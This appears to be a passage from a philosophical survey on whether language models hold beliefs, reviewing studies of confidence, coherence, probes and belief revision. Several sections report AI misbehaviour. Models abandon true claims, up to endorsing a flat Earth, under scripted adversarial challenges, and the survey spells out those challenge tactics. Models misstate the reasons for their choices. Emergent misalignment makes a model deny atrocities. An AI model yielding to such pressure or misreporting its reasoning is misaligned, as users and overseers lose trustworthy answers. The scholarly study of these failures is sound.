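Smolin and Wilder also ran a less charitable test. They put the instructed threshold $\tau$ directly into the formula, with the same $\alpha$ and $\beta$ for all framings:

$$\operatorname{logit} \Pr(a = 1 \mid z) = \alpha + \beta\,[\operatorname{logit}(z) - \operatorname{logit}(\tau)].$$

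The model that always used 30% would do badly on this test. The researchers estimated the formula from two framings and tested it on the remaining one, did the same with domains, and then tested a new framing in a new domain. For the most capable models, concordance was close to 1, and the predictions accounted for roughly 60% to 80% of the variation. Weaker models were much harder to predict here than in the main analysis. So coherence depends partly on the separate thresholds in the weaker models, but not in the most capable ones.

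Wilder argues in a blog post that some standard of rationality is unavoidable, because any behaviour makes sense if one attributes bizarre enough beliefs and preferences. He adds that predictability isn't enough, since a system can be perfectly predictable without having beliefs. His reasons are close to Davidson's and Dennett's, but he has the advantage that he can state exactly how much rationality he assumes.

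This standard may not exclude everything it should. A hospital spreadsheet could calculate a patient's risk of kidney disease from age and blood pressure, report it as a percentage, and recommend screening whenever the risk exceeded a threshold the user had typed in. It would pass all these tests on that one subject. A follower of Dennett might accept that the spreadsheet has a very thin sort of belief, and add that a model has a much richer one because the same method also works for werewolves and survey experiments. Someone with Schwitzgebel's view would want to see more of the usual pattern of dispositions. Smolin and Wilder acknowledge that a sceptic could accept all their results and still deny that models have beliefs.

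### Stated confidence and choices

Another approach is to take a model's stated probability as its belief and check whether its actions fit. Yamin, Tang and colleagues, including Wilder, did this in *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (2026). They tested GPT-5 with high and with minimal reasoning, DeepSeek R1 and Llama 4 Scout. The models assessed patients for heart disease, for diabetes, and for causes of fever and of crying in children. For each of 200 cases per task, the researchers asked for a probability in one conversation and, in another, for a decision to diagnose the condition, rule it out or defer.

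If a model's stated probability includes all its information about whether a patient is ill, its decision should not improve the prediction. Suppose a model gives two patients a 20% chance of heart disease but diagnoses only one of them, and that one turns out to have it. If this keeps happening, the model's decisions draw on information missing from its stated probabilities. Yamin and colleagues found that decisions contained some such information in all 16 combinations of model and task.

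For the stronger models, however, the decision added little information beyond the stated probability. The researchers trained a statistical program to predict the true diagnosis from the model's stated probability, then gave it the model's decision as well. Adding the decision reduced the program's error by an average of 15% for Llama 4 Scout, but only by about 5% for GPT-5 with high reasoning. The models also mostly acted in the direction of their stated beliefs. In nine of the 16 combinations, choices clearly shifted towards diagnosis as the stated probability rose, and only Llama, in the fever task, clearly violated the expected order.

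Pal, Kitanovski and colleagues got much worse results from seven older models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, in *Knowing What You Know Is Not Enough* (2025). They used 366 questions from the forecasting site Metaculus, such as whether OpenAI, DeepMind or Anthropic would have revenue of at least 100 billion dollars in 2027. After measuring a model's confidence, they showed it a market price in a separate prompt and asked it to bet up to 100 dollars. If the price implies a 45% chance and the model's confidence is 70%, it should bet on yes.

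At most 79% of any model's bets were on the side its confidence implied, and the GPT models bet on the opposite side more often than not. Most of the models could do the arithmetic. In a warm-up with a fair coin and a market that put heads at 25%, GPT-4o and both Gemini models chose exactly the right bet.

Treating the market price as evidence of other people's forecasts doesn't explain this. A model that starts at 70% and moves some of the way towards a price of 45% should still bet on yes, only less. To switch sides, it needs a new estimate below the price. It could have made one, because the betting prompt told it to form its own estimate and let it reason first, while one of the two methods for measuring confidence allowed only a one-letter answer.

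The bets were fairly stable. Pal and colleagues told the models to maximise their winnings in one version and to value money on a logarithmic scale in another, and the sides the models chose in the two versions had a correlation of about 90%. This looks like the pattern an interpreter would put in an access table, with one credence when the model considers the question alone and another when it faces a market. Pal and colleagues suggest that their measures of confidence may miss the belief that guides the bets, or that the models may have no fixed confidence at all.

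Smolin and Wilder found no sign of a second credence, but their prompts didn't mention a market price, and most of their models were newer. To find out which difference mattered, someone could ask current models Pal and colleagues' questions with and without the price.

Pal and colleagues also asked 400 trivia questions and offered the models a search tool to use if they were unsure. The researchers didn't specify how unsure a model had to be, and checked only whether it searched more often when its confidence was lower. Most models did to some extent, but under one of the two measures of confidence, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral Small searched about as often whether their confidence was high or low. Smolin and Wilder's main analysis was equally lenient about thresholds, so leniency alone can't explain why their models did better.

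A model's confidence can also be a good guide to the truth without reliably predicting what the model will do. A forecaster is *well calibrated* if, for example, about 70% of the events it gives a 70% chance happen. In Pal and colleagues' experiments, which also tested how models respond to a user's challenge, calibration had an average correlation of only 0.17 with acting on one's confidence. Accuracy or skill at the task had a correlation of 0.51 with it.

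Kumaran (2026), in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, had four models answer a question, report their confidence, and then decide whether to give the answer to a user or abstain. The reported confidence predicted whether a model would give its answer better than it predicted whether the answer was right. For an interpretationist, this makes the reports look more like beliefs, though not especially accurate ones.

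*Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026) reports that models kept answering when wrong answers carried heavy penalties, even though their own confidence scores were informative enough to support a much better policy. This result is compatible with evidence that a model's confidence predicts when it abstains. A model may abstain on the questions it is least confident about, but do so far too rarely for the penalty. Its choices would then follow the order of its confidence but use the wrong threshold, like those of the weaker models in Smolin and Wilder's study.

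### Probabilities that don't fit together

In Smolin and Wilder's study, all the questions about a case concern the same event. Beliefs about different events also have to fit together, and even capable models often give probabilities that don't. Yamin and colleagues asked models for a patient's overall probability of disease and then for the probability given some further fact. Suppose a model gives a patient a 10% chance of diabetes overall, but 12% if they exercise and 20% if they don't, and puts the chance that they exercise at 50%. The overall figure should then be 16%. The models' errors of this kind were typically much larger than those of a simple statistical program, and the models whose decisions best fitted their stated probabilities did no better than the others.

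Goldstein's casino had the same problem, and the errors there came from separate conversations. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026) confirms that the separation matters. When a model gave its probabilities in different conversations, they often broke basic rules, such as the rule that the probabilities of all possible outcomes must add up to 100%. Within a single conversation, the stronger models were mostly coherent. Someone who counts a separate believer in each conversation would expect this difference, but so would someone who thinks the model adjusts its later answers to fit the earlier ones it can read.

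A coherent believer must also change its probabilities in the right way when it gets new evidence. Suppose a model gives a patient a 10% chance of having a disease, and says that a certain test is positive for 80% of people with the disease and 20% of people without it. If the test is positive, Bayes' theorem gives

$$\frac{0.1 \times 0.8}{0.1 \times 0.8 + 0.9 \times 0.2} \approx 31\%.$$

A model that now answers 50% is not following its own figures.

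Chen, Jörke and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs are not (consistently) Bayesian*, measured this sort of departure, which they call the information processing gap. They compared several ways for a model to take in new evidence. With some, the model's probabilities changed almost exactly as Bayes' theorem requires, while with others the model seemed to follow a rule of thumb it had learnt. The rule of thumb often led to better results on the task. Chen and colleagues conclude that the models' picture of the world is partly wrong, so reasoning correctly from it can lead to worse results.

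This is awkward for an interpreter who wants to presume both coherence and truth. If the model in the example is wrong about how reliable the test is, its incoherent answer of 50% may be closer to the truth than 31%. The interpreter can treat the figures the model gave about the test as its beliefs and the final answer as a lapse, or treat the final answer as the belief and the other figures as poor reports of what the model has learnt. The better choice would depend on which attribution predicts what the model does next, such as whether it recommends treatment.

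As with decisions, larger models do better. *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?* tested models without post-training from five families and found that the larger and more capable ones came closer to following the theorem.

### The reasons a model gives

Lewis's principles of Rationalization and Manifestation together suggest that a subject's stated reasons should normally match the reasons it acts on. In *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making*, Freedman and Toni (2026) compared the reasons models gave for their choices with the reasons that best explained those choices. They asked models to choose between two drugs, policies or pieces of software. Each option had a low, medium or high score on each of four attributes, and neither was better on all four, so one drug might be more effective and the other safer. The model chose an option and named the attribute that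 mattered most.

For each model, the researchers estimated from past choices how much weight it gave each attribute, then used these weights to predict new choices. The predictions were right 80.4% of the time, more often than those of a rule that weighted all attributes equally. But the model named the attribute that best explained the predicted choice only 61.0% of the time.

Some of this disagreement is harmless, because when two attributes matter almost equally, it is hard to say which mattered more. In the quarter of cases with the smallest gap between the top two attributes, the model's stated reason differed from the inferred one 42% of the time, compared with 11% in the quarter with the largest gap. Models also almost never named an irrelevant attribute, such as the symmetry of a drug's packaging.

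In 314 cases where the stated and inferred reasons differed, the researchers then removed one or the other from the description. Removing the inferred reason changed the model's choice 59% of the time, compared with 36% for the stated reason. An interpreter predicting a model's next choice should therefore usually rely more on its past choices than on its explanation of them.

Freedman and Toni call this a weak form of "superficial belief", an idea they take from Schwitzgebel. In Lewis's terms, though, they measured something closer to desire. The prompt gave the exact safety and effectiveness of each drug, so the model had little to be uncertain about, and the weights show its priorities. The study supports the claim that models have fairly stable priorities in such choices and describe them imperfectly, but it is little evidence of what models believe.

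### Why the studies can disagree

The studies tested different models, and the older ones generally did worse. But the studies would disagree even about the same model, because they require different kinds of consistency. Suppose a model is told to screen anyone with at least a one-in-three chance of disease, and it gives the following answers about four patients, each in a separate conversation.

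| Patient | Chance of disease | Chance of no disease | Screen? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10% | 95% | No |
| B | 20% | 85% | No |
| C | 40% | 70% | No |
| D | 60% | 50% | Yes |

These answers would pass Smolin and Wilder's main analysis. The model screens the patient it considers most likely to be ill, and a threshold of about 50% explains all four decisions. The answers about patient C would fail their stricter test, because the model puts the risk at 40% and doesn't screen. The answers about every patient would fail a test of whether the probabilities add up, and a gambler could use the figures to make a Dutch book against the model.

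Whether this model has beliefs about the patients depends on what the interpreter wants to use the attribution for. An interpreter who says the model thinks D is more likely than A to be ill can predict whom it will screen, which is the kind of success Dennett asks for. Attributing a credence of exactly 0.4 that C is ill predicts the model's behaviour less well, because its answer of 70% when asked how likely C is not to be ill suggests a credence of 0.3. It seems reasonable to attribute the comparison and treat the exact number as a rough measurement. Lewis's "more or less" allows for this, and Yamin and colleagues likewise think that an agent can truly have beliefs that don't obey all the laws of probability.

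Results also depend on how a study measures belief. A single answer contains some noise, and a study that treats it as the belief will count the noise as inconsistency. Smolin and Wilder reduce this problem by combining many answers, although for the best models the stated probability alone retained over 90% of the predictive performance. For the older models that Pal and colleagues tested, asking a question 100 times and counting how often the answer stayed the same predicted a model's actions much better than asking it to state a probability, even though the two methods were about equally well calibrated.

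### Beyond a single decision

Smolin and Wilder's results cover one-off decisions with two possible states of the world and all the details of the case in the prompt. This is a good test of whether a model judges the same evidence the same way each time. It is weaker evidence about facts stored in the weights, such as the lengths of rivers, or about a belief that has to last through a long task.

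The evidence from longer tasks is less favourable. *BayesBench* (Samanta et al., 2026) tested seven models with 3 to 70 billion parameters on evidence that arrived over several turns. Larger models were better at working out the hidden pattern behind the evidence, and their estimates sometimes matched the correct Bayesian ones. But this didn't reliably improve their predictions of what would happen next, so, like Cherniak's man below the dam, they often had the right premises without using them.

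*Probing the Lack of Stable Internal Beliefs in LLMs* used a version of twenty questions in which the model had to choose a target secretly and then answer yes or no to a user's guesses. The researchers found that the target seemed to shift as the game went on. Unlike a person, who can remember a target without saying it, a model that hasn't written its target down has only its weights and the conversation so far. It may therefore have to settle on a target again with each answer, and several may fit the answers it has already given. An interpreter who attributed a belief about the target on the first turn would soon make wrong predictions, even if each answer was sensible. If the model could first write the target in private notes, the attribution would be more likely to hold throughout the game.

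## Whether belief changes when answers change under pressure

In the guessing game in *Probing the Lack of Stable Internal Beliefs in LLMs*, a model's secret target seemed to shift although the user did nothing but ask questions. Users also argue, plead and insist. An interpreter can read the earlier example, in which a model went from two moons of Mars to three when the user objected, in four ways:

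- *Revision*: the model believed that Mars has two moons and now believes that it has three.
- *Compliance*: the model still believes that Mars has two moons, but says three because the user seems to want a different answer.
- *Role*: the model has started to play a character, or a game, in which Mars has three moons.
- *No belief*: the model never had a belief about the number of moons, so it had nothing to revise.

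If the model revised a belief, its beliefs may be coherent before and after, but it is far too easy to persuade. If it complied without changing its mind, its beliefs may be coherent and only its statement insincere, which Lewis's principle of Manifestation allows when a subject has a reason to deceive. If it took up a role, the second answer is part of a performance. An interpreter who prefers to attribute fewer beliefs will say that the model had no belief on the matter.

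Revision would be a poor response to this particular objection. Suppose the model starts with a credence of 0.95 that Mars has two moons, which is odds of 19 to 1. The objection should reverse its answer only if users are more than 19 times as likely to object to a wrong answer as to a right one. If they object to 40% of wrong answers and 10% of right ones, the model's credence should fall only to

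$$\frac{0.95 \times 0.1}{0.95 \times 0.1 + 0.05 \times 0.4} \approx 0.83,$$

and it should still say two. An interpreter who presumes rationality therefore has some reason to prefer compliance or role play to revision, but other evidence could outweigh it.

### What the model does next

Suppose that later in the conversation the user asks for a shopping list for a classroom model of Mars, with one polystyrene ball for the planet and one for each moon. Then a colleague takes over the keyboard and asks how many moons Mars has.

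| Reading | Balls on the list | Answer to the colleague | What makes the model give way |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revision | Four | Three | Evidence, especially where the model was unsure |
| Compliance | Three, unless the user seems likely to mind | Two | Insistence |
| Role | Four within the game, three outside it | Two, unless the colleague joins the game | An invitation to play |
| No belief | Three or four | Two or three | Nothing in particular |

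These tests are less decisive for a model than for a person. The model's concession is part of its context, so it may put four balls on the list just because the word "three" appears a few lines earlier. A researcher can reduce this problem by asking for something that depends less directly on the fact, such as the names of the moons.

Under another test, from *Do Large Language Models Defend Their Beliefs Consistently?*, a model may be deferential or stubborn overall, but on average it shouldn't defer more often when it is more confident. A model that fails probably isn't revising its beliefs sensibly. Passing doesn't rule out mere compliance, though, since people who want to please also find it harder to say something they are sure is false.

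Repeating a question isn't enough to show how firmly a model holds its answer. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) found in *Illusions of Confidence?* that answers a model gave with perfect consistency could collapse under mild interference. As a holist about belief would expect, answers held up better when the model was also consistent about neighbouring facts, which for the moons might include their names and who discovered them.

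Resistance isn't always a good sign either. *When Should Models Change Their Minds?* (Xu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three failures: dropping a belief that the model should keep, keeping one that it should update, and letting irrelevant text affect the answer. A model that still said a planet had two moons after astronomers announced a third would be holding to its answer, but it wouldn't be responding to evidence as a believer should.

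### Five obvious falsehoods

Sokol, Ganapini and Chawla (2026), in *Do LLMs have core beliefs?*, tried to talk models out of facts that hardly anyone doubts. Each conversation began with one of five false statements: the Earth is flat, the Apollo Moon landing was fake, Barcelona is the capital of Spain, evolution is false, or 2 + 2 = 5. Once the model had rejected the statement, the researchers worked through an *adversarial dialogue tree*, a branching set of prepared challenges of four kinds:

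- *Epistemic*: the model only repeats its training data and can't check it, so it doesn't know that the Earth is round.
- *Relational*: the model and the user are partners, and a partner would trust the user over anonymous texts.
- *Concession exploitation*: the model has admitted that it lacks certainty, so it must now apply this admission to arithmetic.
- *Meta-argumentative*: the user stops discussing the Earth and criticises how the model argues, for example by accusing it of conceding a point and then slipping away.

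None of these challenges includes evidence about the Earth, Spain or the Moon. A model *capitulates* if it endorses the false statement or openly suspends judgement about the true one. It doesn't capitulate if it says it can't be certain but continues to affirm the true statement.

The researchers tested eight models available in October 2025, including GPT-4o and Claude Opus 4, and eight successors in February 2026, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6. They ran five fresh conversations for each combination of model and statement. All eight older models gave in, typically after three to eight turns, and appeals to friendship or partnership were enough.

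### What the newer models did

Accounts of the newer models seem to conflict. In a supplement from March 2026, Sokol and colleagues report that GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 resisted pressure in all five domains, and that GPT-5.2 never capitulated in 65 turns. Yet the abstract of the March version of *Do LLMs have core beliefs?* says that recent models "still failed under pressure".

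The full texts largely resolve the conflict. Sixty-five turns on five statements is 13 per statement, whereas the October 2026 version describes a sequence of 20 challenges. In that version, Sokol and colleagues explain that some newer models resisted the challenges that had worked on the older ones. The researchers then used sceptical arguments about knowledge and, if those failed, criticised the models' way of arguing. All of these models eventually gave in. The supplement also describes a separate test in which GPT-5.2, after being instructed to be friendly, withdrew its commitment to the claim that the Moon landing happened.

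So all the models could be moved, though the newer ones were harder to move. It is difficult to judge how much harder, because the October version gives two conflicting accounts of the procedure. In one, the challenges depend on the model's answers and stop when it gives in. In the other, every model gets the same 20 challenges in the same order. If the researchers adapted their challenges to the more resistant models, those models took a harder test.

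The scoring also makes capitulation easy to find. A model counts as capitulating if it does so in any one of its five conversations. If it had an independent 20% chance of capitulating in each, it would do so at least once with probability

$$1 - 0.8^5 \approx 67\%.$$

This suits Sokol and colleagues' question, which is whether a commitment *can* give way. They don't report how often each model gave in, so we can't tell from their results whether a model does so rarely or nearly always.

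Some of the capitulations don't look much like changes of belief. The friendly GPT-5.2 said that it couldn't independently verify its training text and offered 50% to represent suspended judgement, but it never said that the landing was fake. In one exchange that the supplement marks as capitulation, DeepSeek Reasoner agreed to adopt the user's perspective, but only as "commitments within our dialogue" and not as claims about the outside world. The October version excludes answers that a model openly frames as hypothetical or accommodating, so the same answer might not count there. At other points, DeepSeek Reasoner stated without qualification that the Earth is flat.

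Gemini 3 Pro answered that evolution is false, then retracted this when the user pushed once more. Its explanation was that it had been trying to go along with the user's framework. That fits compliance or role play better than a change of belief, although Freedman and Toni's results are a reason not to rely too heavily on a model's account of its own choices.

### Whether belief needs fixed points

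Sokol and colleagues look for something more demanding than belief. They distinguish how certain someone is of a claim from how *central* it is. A claim is more central the more else the person would have to revise if it turned out to be false. You may be certain that you had toast this morning, but little depends on it. Giving up 2 + 2 = 4 would undermine counting and measurement, and anyone who denied the Moon landings would have to reject much of the historical record. The researchers chose the claim that Madrid is the capital of Spain as their least central case.

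The researchers expect a believer to protect central beliefs even after losing an argument. Someone who can't find the flaw in a clever proof that 2 + 2 = 5 will normally say that there must be one. No model said this when it gave in. The models held firm only until they ran out of rebuttals, a pattern the researchers summarise as "argument all the way down".

This is a reason to doubt that the five commitments are core beliefs, but not that they are beliefs. Sokol and colleagues say their argument doesn't require settling whether models have beliefs. Davidson's interpreter needs most of a subject's beliefs to stay in place at any one time, but can allow any particular one to change. Quine thought every belief was open to revision, although revising the central ones is more disruptive. If a skilled debater could talk someone out of any single belief, an interpreter could still say what that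 person believed before and after. The interpreter would struggle if a single conversation dislodged hundreds of beliefs at once, but these conversations attacked one statement at a time.

It would help to know which of the model's other answers changed. After GPT-4o accepted that the Earth is flat, it described horizons as edges and the sun as a lamp circling overhead. Drawing out a claim's consequences in this way is a mark of belief, but Sokol and colleagues note that someone reasoning from a supposition would do the same. A better check might be to ask the model for help with a flight from Chile to Australia, since the usual flat-Earth map makes that route far longer than it really is. If the model gives the real flight time, it was only supposing that the Earth is flat.

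The sceptical arguments allow a further check. "You learned everything from data you can't verify" applies equally to the Moon landing, the capital of Spain and the existence of Australia, so a model that accepted the argument should suspend judgement about all of them. If it withdraws only the statement under attack and still answers other questions normally, it is hard to see the withdrawal as a change of belief made for the reason the user gave.

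### What a human comparison would need

Sokol and colleagues didn't put people through the same conversations, and they say their study doesn't establish a difference between people and models. They propose giving human participants the same script. They predict that people will concede the argument but keep the belief more often than models do, and that people who do give up the belief will do so in different ways.

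Such a study of people would be hard to match exactly to the one on models. A researcher can restart a model five times with no memory of the previous conversation, while a person who has heard the argument once remembers it. Researchers would therefore have to compare each model's five conversations with those of several people, and the rule that one capitulation is enough would make almost any group of people look weak. People can also walk away, as Claude Sonnet 4.5 did when it ended a conversation about arithmetic. Those who stay may agree aloud just to end the session, so researchers would need to ask again later in private, or offer a bet.

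The script may also be unfair to the models. The claim that all your beliefs come from text is close to the truth for a language model but false for a person who has watched ships disappear over the horizon. The Moon landing would make a better comparison than the Earth's shape, because nearly everyone who believes it happened relies on testimony.

### When the conversation simply continues

Answers can also change without pressure. In *Assessing the Belief Consistency of Large Language Models*, Tsujimura, Rikters and colleagues (2026) compared what models believed before and after a conversation grew longer. A model that changes a wrong answer to a right one may have worked something out, so the researchers wrote multiple-choice questions for which every option is correct. An invented example is to choose a prime number from 3, 5 and 7. If a model leans towards 5 and later towards 7, it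 can't have been correcting a mistake.

Size alone did not make models more consistent, whereas Smolin and Wilder found that predictability generally rose with capability. Further training on code and mathematics improved consistency but also led to more logical failures, so the researchers conclude that consistent belief and consistent-looking text don't always occur together.

This is some evidence for the "no belief" reading, since a shift without pressure can't be compliance. But a leaning towards 5 is more like a choice than a belief about the world. How many moons Mars has doesn't depend on the model's answer, and the model's training text should keep pulling that answer back towards two.

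### How a probe works

Researchers can also look for a belief inside the model. As a model processes a statement, each of its layers, or stages of calculation, produces a long list of numbers called *activations*. A *probe* is a simple classifier that reads a property from these numbers. To train one for truth, researchers take the following steps:

1. They collect statements whose truth they know, such as "China is bigger than the Vatican" (true) and "Russia is smaller than Hungary" (false).
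2. They run the statements through the model and record the activations at one layer, often at the last token.
3. They adjust the probe's own weights until it gives true statements high scores and false ones low scores.
4. They test the probe on statements that played no part in its training.

A common type of probe calculates

$$\text{score} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(w \cdot h + b)}},$$

where $h$ is the list of activations, $w$ is the list of weights and $b$ is a constant. Suppose there were only two activations instead of thousands, with weights of 2 and −1 and $b = 0$. A statement with activations of 1.5 and 0.5 would give $w \cdot h = 2.5$ and a score of about 0.92. One with activations of −0.5 and 1 would give −2 and a score of about 0.12. The probe receives only the activations and never the words.

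*Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) describes a probe that classified unseen statements with 94% accuracy from layer 12 of Llama-3-8B. A model that gives a wrong answer may therefore still have represented the right one, as the compliance reading requires.

But the probe may have learnt to detect something other than truth. Daniel Herrmann and Benjamin Levinstein's *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* describes their earlier tests of another team's probes on sentences with negations, such as "Paris is not the capital of France". Accuracy on common facts fell from over 80% to between 40% and 60%, about as good as guessing. Perhaps the probes had been detecting words that usually appear together, as "Paris", "capital" and "France" do even in the false sentence.

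### Standards for an internal belief

Herrmann and Levinstein propose four criteria for treating an internal state as a belief. A state can meet each of them to a greater or lesser degree:

- *Accuracy*: the state mostly distinguishes truths from falsehoods on subjects where we would expect the model to be right.
- *Coherence*: the state is the same for "the cup is to the right of the dog" and "the dog is to the left of the cup", is opposite for a statement and its negation, and extends to combinations of statements.
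- *Uniformity*: the same method of decoding works for cities, numbers and plants.
- *Use*: the model draws on the state in producing its output.

The first two closely resemble the truth and coherence presumptions. Herrmann and Levinstein point out that an interpreter of a foreign language starts with whether it is raining, not with monetary policy, and they choose test questions in a similar way. They considered requiring only that a model's beliefs be reasonable given its training, which they recognise is closer to Lewis's version of charity, but decided against it because reasonableness is much harder to test. As a result, their method could overlook a model whose false beliefs are reasonable because someone trained it on falsehoods.

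To test whether a model uses the information a probe finds, researchers can change the activations so that the model represents a true statement as false, then check whether its answers get worse in the expected way. If the answers don't change, the probe has found information that the model contains but doesn't rely on.

Mendozza and Søgaard (2026), in *LLM Beliefs Are in Their Heads*, applied all four criteria. They trained probes on the *residual stream*, the running record that each layer reads and adds to, and on single *attention heads*, which carry information from earlier tokens to later ones. Large models did well on accuracy. When the researchers pushed activations along the direction the probes had found, the models' behaviour reliably changed, which is good evidence of use. Training on varied data produced a direction that worked across subjects. The models did only moderately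 well on coherence, the criterion an interpreter would most want a contradictory model to meet.

All four criteria apply to a model at a single moment. Herrmann and Levinstein leave open whether its beliefs must also last, although they think it may be reasonable to expect some stability within a conversation. A state could therefore meet every criterion before the user objects, then reverse in response and meet every criterion again. That would be good evidence that the model changed its belief, even if the change was unwise.

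### Changing what counts as true

Dies, Maynard and colleagues (2025), in *Representational and Behavioral Stability of Truth in Large Language Models*, compared probes with answers in sixteen open models. They used true and false statements about cities, medicines and words, along with two kinds of statement that are neither true nor false. Some came from well-known fiction, such as the statement that Bikini Bottom is in the Pacific Ocean. Others used names the researchers had made up, such as the statement that the city of Norminsk is in Jamoates.

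They then changed which of these statements counted as true. For the probes, they relabelled the invented statements as true and retrained the probes. For the answers, they put 100 of the invented statements in the prompt and asked whether a real fact, such as that Surat is in India, was true, false or neither. They called it a *retraction* when a real fact stopped counting as true.

Retractions reached 32.7% for the probes and 36.3% for the answers. In both cases, unfamiliar invented statements caused the most retractions, and familiar fiction far fewer. Models may have learnt how to classify statements about Bikini Bottom but have no settled way to classify those about the invented Norminsk, which they represent much like real facts.

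The two percentages measure different things. When the prompt changes, the model processes different text and may come to treat Surat differently. When the researchers retrain the probe, the model and its activations for the statement about Surat stay the same, and only the probe's boundary between true and untrue moves. A retraction caused by retraining the probe is therefore a change in the interpretation, much like deciding that a speaker uses "yawl" in a nonstandard way. An interpreter who appeals to a model's steady internal state has to consider that another reasonable probe might classify the same state differently.

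### Claims made in character

The study of historical role play that Beckmann and Butlin cite, *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (Sturgeon, Africa and Black 2026), combines probes with challenges. The researchers had models speak as Darwin and other people from the past, and looked at falsehoods those people would have accepted, such as that the aether transmits light waves. They also studied *emergent misalignment*, in which training on narrow bad material, such as harmful medical advice, makes a model broadly malicious, so that it may, for example, deny historical atrocities.

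They measured how far each kind of training moved the falsehoods on a scale where 0 is the average score for false statements and 1 the average for true ones. They also put a falsehood in the model's mouth, replied "Are you sure? Many experts disagree", and recorded whether the model stood by it. Finally, they asked questions whose answers depended on it. These are the results for Llama 3.3 70B:

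| Training | Shift towards "true" | Stands by the falsehood | Reasons from the falsehood |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sample answers in character | 0.05 | 14% | 35% |
| Deeper character training | 0.12 | 62% | 70% |
| Emergent misalignment | 0.28 | 56% | 82% |

The model that had learnt from sample answers sounded like Darwin but usually dropped Darwin's errors when challenged, often while staying in character. When challenged on claims that Darwin's contemporaries got right, it stood by them 65% of the time. Here pressure moved the model's answers towards the truth and towards what the probe indicated. Changing an answer under pressure can therefore reveal a belief or conceal one, depending on whether the first answer was sincere.

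The supplement to *Do LLMs have core beliefs?* argues that if a change of persona can remove a model's resistance to pressure, the resistance didn't come from a stable view of the world. But the personas that Sturgeon and colleagues induced by prompting barely changed the internal representation of truth, so the friendly GPT-5.2 may still have represented the Moon landing as real when it declined to say so. No one outside OpenAI can check this with a probe, because the model's activations aren't public.

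The probe alone would have predicted the models' behaviour poorly. Models that had learnt from sample answers maintained a falsehood after a challenge about 7% of the time if it scored one standard deviation below average, and 27% of the time if it scored one standard deviation above. They usually abandoned even the higher-scoring falsehoods. Training had also moved these falsehoods by only 0.05 on the scale, to 0.43, so they must have started well above the average falsehood. Sturgeon and colleagues acknowledge that their probes may partly track how plausible a statement sounds.

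### Why internal findings need behaviour

A lawyer may assume throughout a trial that a client is innocent without believing it. Philosophers call this *acceptance*, which means treating a claim as good enough to act on for some purpose. Friedman and Duede (2026), in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, argue that current probes can't distinguish acceptance from belief. Both can influence what a model does, apply to many subjects and be fairly coherent. But a belief should depend on the evidence in every setting, while acceptance varies with what is at stake. To tell them apart, an interpreter has to vary the evidence and the stakes and watch what the model does.

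Friedman and Duede think fragmented belief raises the same problem. If a model has one belief when it answers questions and another when it buys tickets, a probe trained only on plain statements will detect at most one of them. They also worry that researchers find the concepts they went looking for. "True" and "widely believed by experts" may apply to exactly the same sentences in the training set, so researchers can't tell from the probe which of the two it detects.

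Herrmann and Levinstein would reply that behaviour is a poor basis for interpreting a language model, since nobody can, for example, pay it for an honest forecast. They look for better evidence inside the model. Their argument is weaker for models that act as agents, because an interpreter can compare their choices with their statements.

The disagreement is smaller than it seems. Sturgeon and colleagues applied probes in several circumstances and compared the results with what the models defended and inferred. If a state stays the same while the stakes, the persona and the stated answer all change, it looks less like acceptance and more like belief. Friedman and Duede are right that a probe can't establish this by itself, but researchers can use one alongside other observations as they vary the circumstances. Sokol and colleagues suggest a next step, which is to examine a model's representation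 of the statement at the moment its answer changes under pressure.

### When an internal state may overrule an answer

Suppose a probe indicates that the model still represents Mars as having two moons after it has said three. Lewis's interpreter knows every physical fact about the subject, so the interpreter can use this as evidence. But an interpretationist can treat the activation as a belief about Mars only if it normally does what such a belief would do, such as guiding the model's answers, inferences and plans. Being readable by a probe isn't enough. Researchers have to establish that the activation has this role from the model's behaviour in other conversations.

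If they have done so, Dennett would go by the state rather than the answer when the state better predicts what comes next. An interpreter who attributes the belief in two moons expects three balls on the list and a correct answer to the colleague. If both predictions come true, the word "three" was the exception, explained by compliance or role play. Davidson's interpreter, who works from speech and circumstances, would reach the same conclusion a little later.

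The harder case is a model that orders four balls, tells the colleague three, invents a name for the third moon and defends it, while the probe still indicates two. For Dennett, the internal state no longer affects what the model does, so the model believes that there are three moons, at least in this conversation. Lewis's comparison with a faulty pocket calculator seems to support a different conclusion, that the model might still believe in two moons because the state counts as that belief in models of its kind.

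But a model that gives way to a user usually isn't broken, as the calculator was. It has the same weights as every other copy, and user objections are ordinary events. If such models regularly stop using the state when someone objects, then the state's normal role is to guide answers *until* someone objects. An access table can record this with one row for conversations in which the user has objected and another for the rest. The probe doesn't justify entering "two" in both rows.

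## Hallucination and the presumption of truth

If a model comes to believe that Mars has a third moon, an interpreter can easily attribute that isolated mistake to it. Hallucinations are a bigger problem, because a model that invents dates, prizes and book titles whenever it lacks the facts may have mostly false beliefs, which Davidson thought was impossible for any believer.

### Why Davidson rules out massive error

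Davidson (2001), in *Subjective, Intersubjective, Objective*, argues that a belief is about something only because of the other beliefs that surround it. To believe that a cat went up an oak tree, someone needs many true beliefs about cats and trees, for example that cats can climb and that trees have leaves or needles. There is no fixed list of these beliefs, but if enough of them are missing, there is no reason to say that the belief is about a tree. False beliefs need this background too. A model can be wrong about the length of the Tagus only if its other beliefs make the mistaken one a belief about the Tagus.

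Davidson also appeals to what causes beliefs. In the simplest cases, as with "Gavagai!" and the rabbits, the interpreter takes a belief to be about whatever causes it, so most such beliefs come out true. Davidson thinks we can't first work out what such beliefs are about and only then ask what causes them.

The speaker and the interpreter might still share mistakes. To rule this out on a large scale, Davidson imagines an interpreter who knows everything about the world and uses the same method. This interpreter would find the speaker mostly right by standards that are in fact correct. The argument assumes that such an interpreter could make sense of the speaker, which someone who believes in massive error might deny. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Donald Davidson*, Davidson came to regret using the example and left it out of his later discussions.

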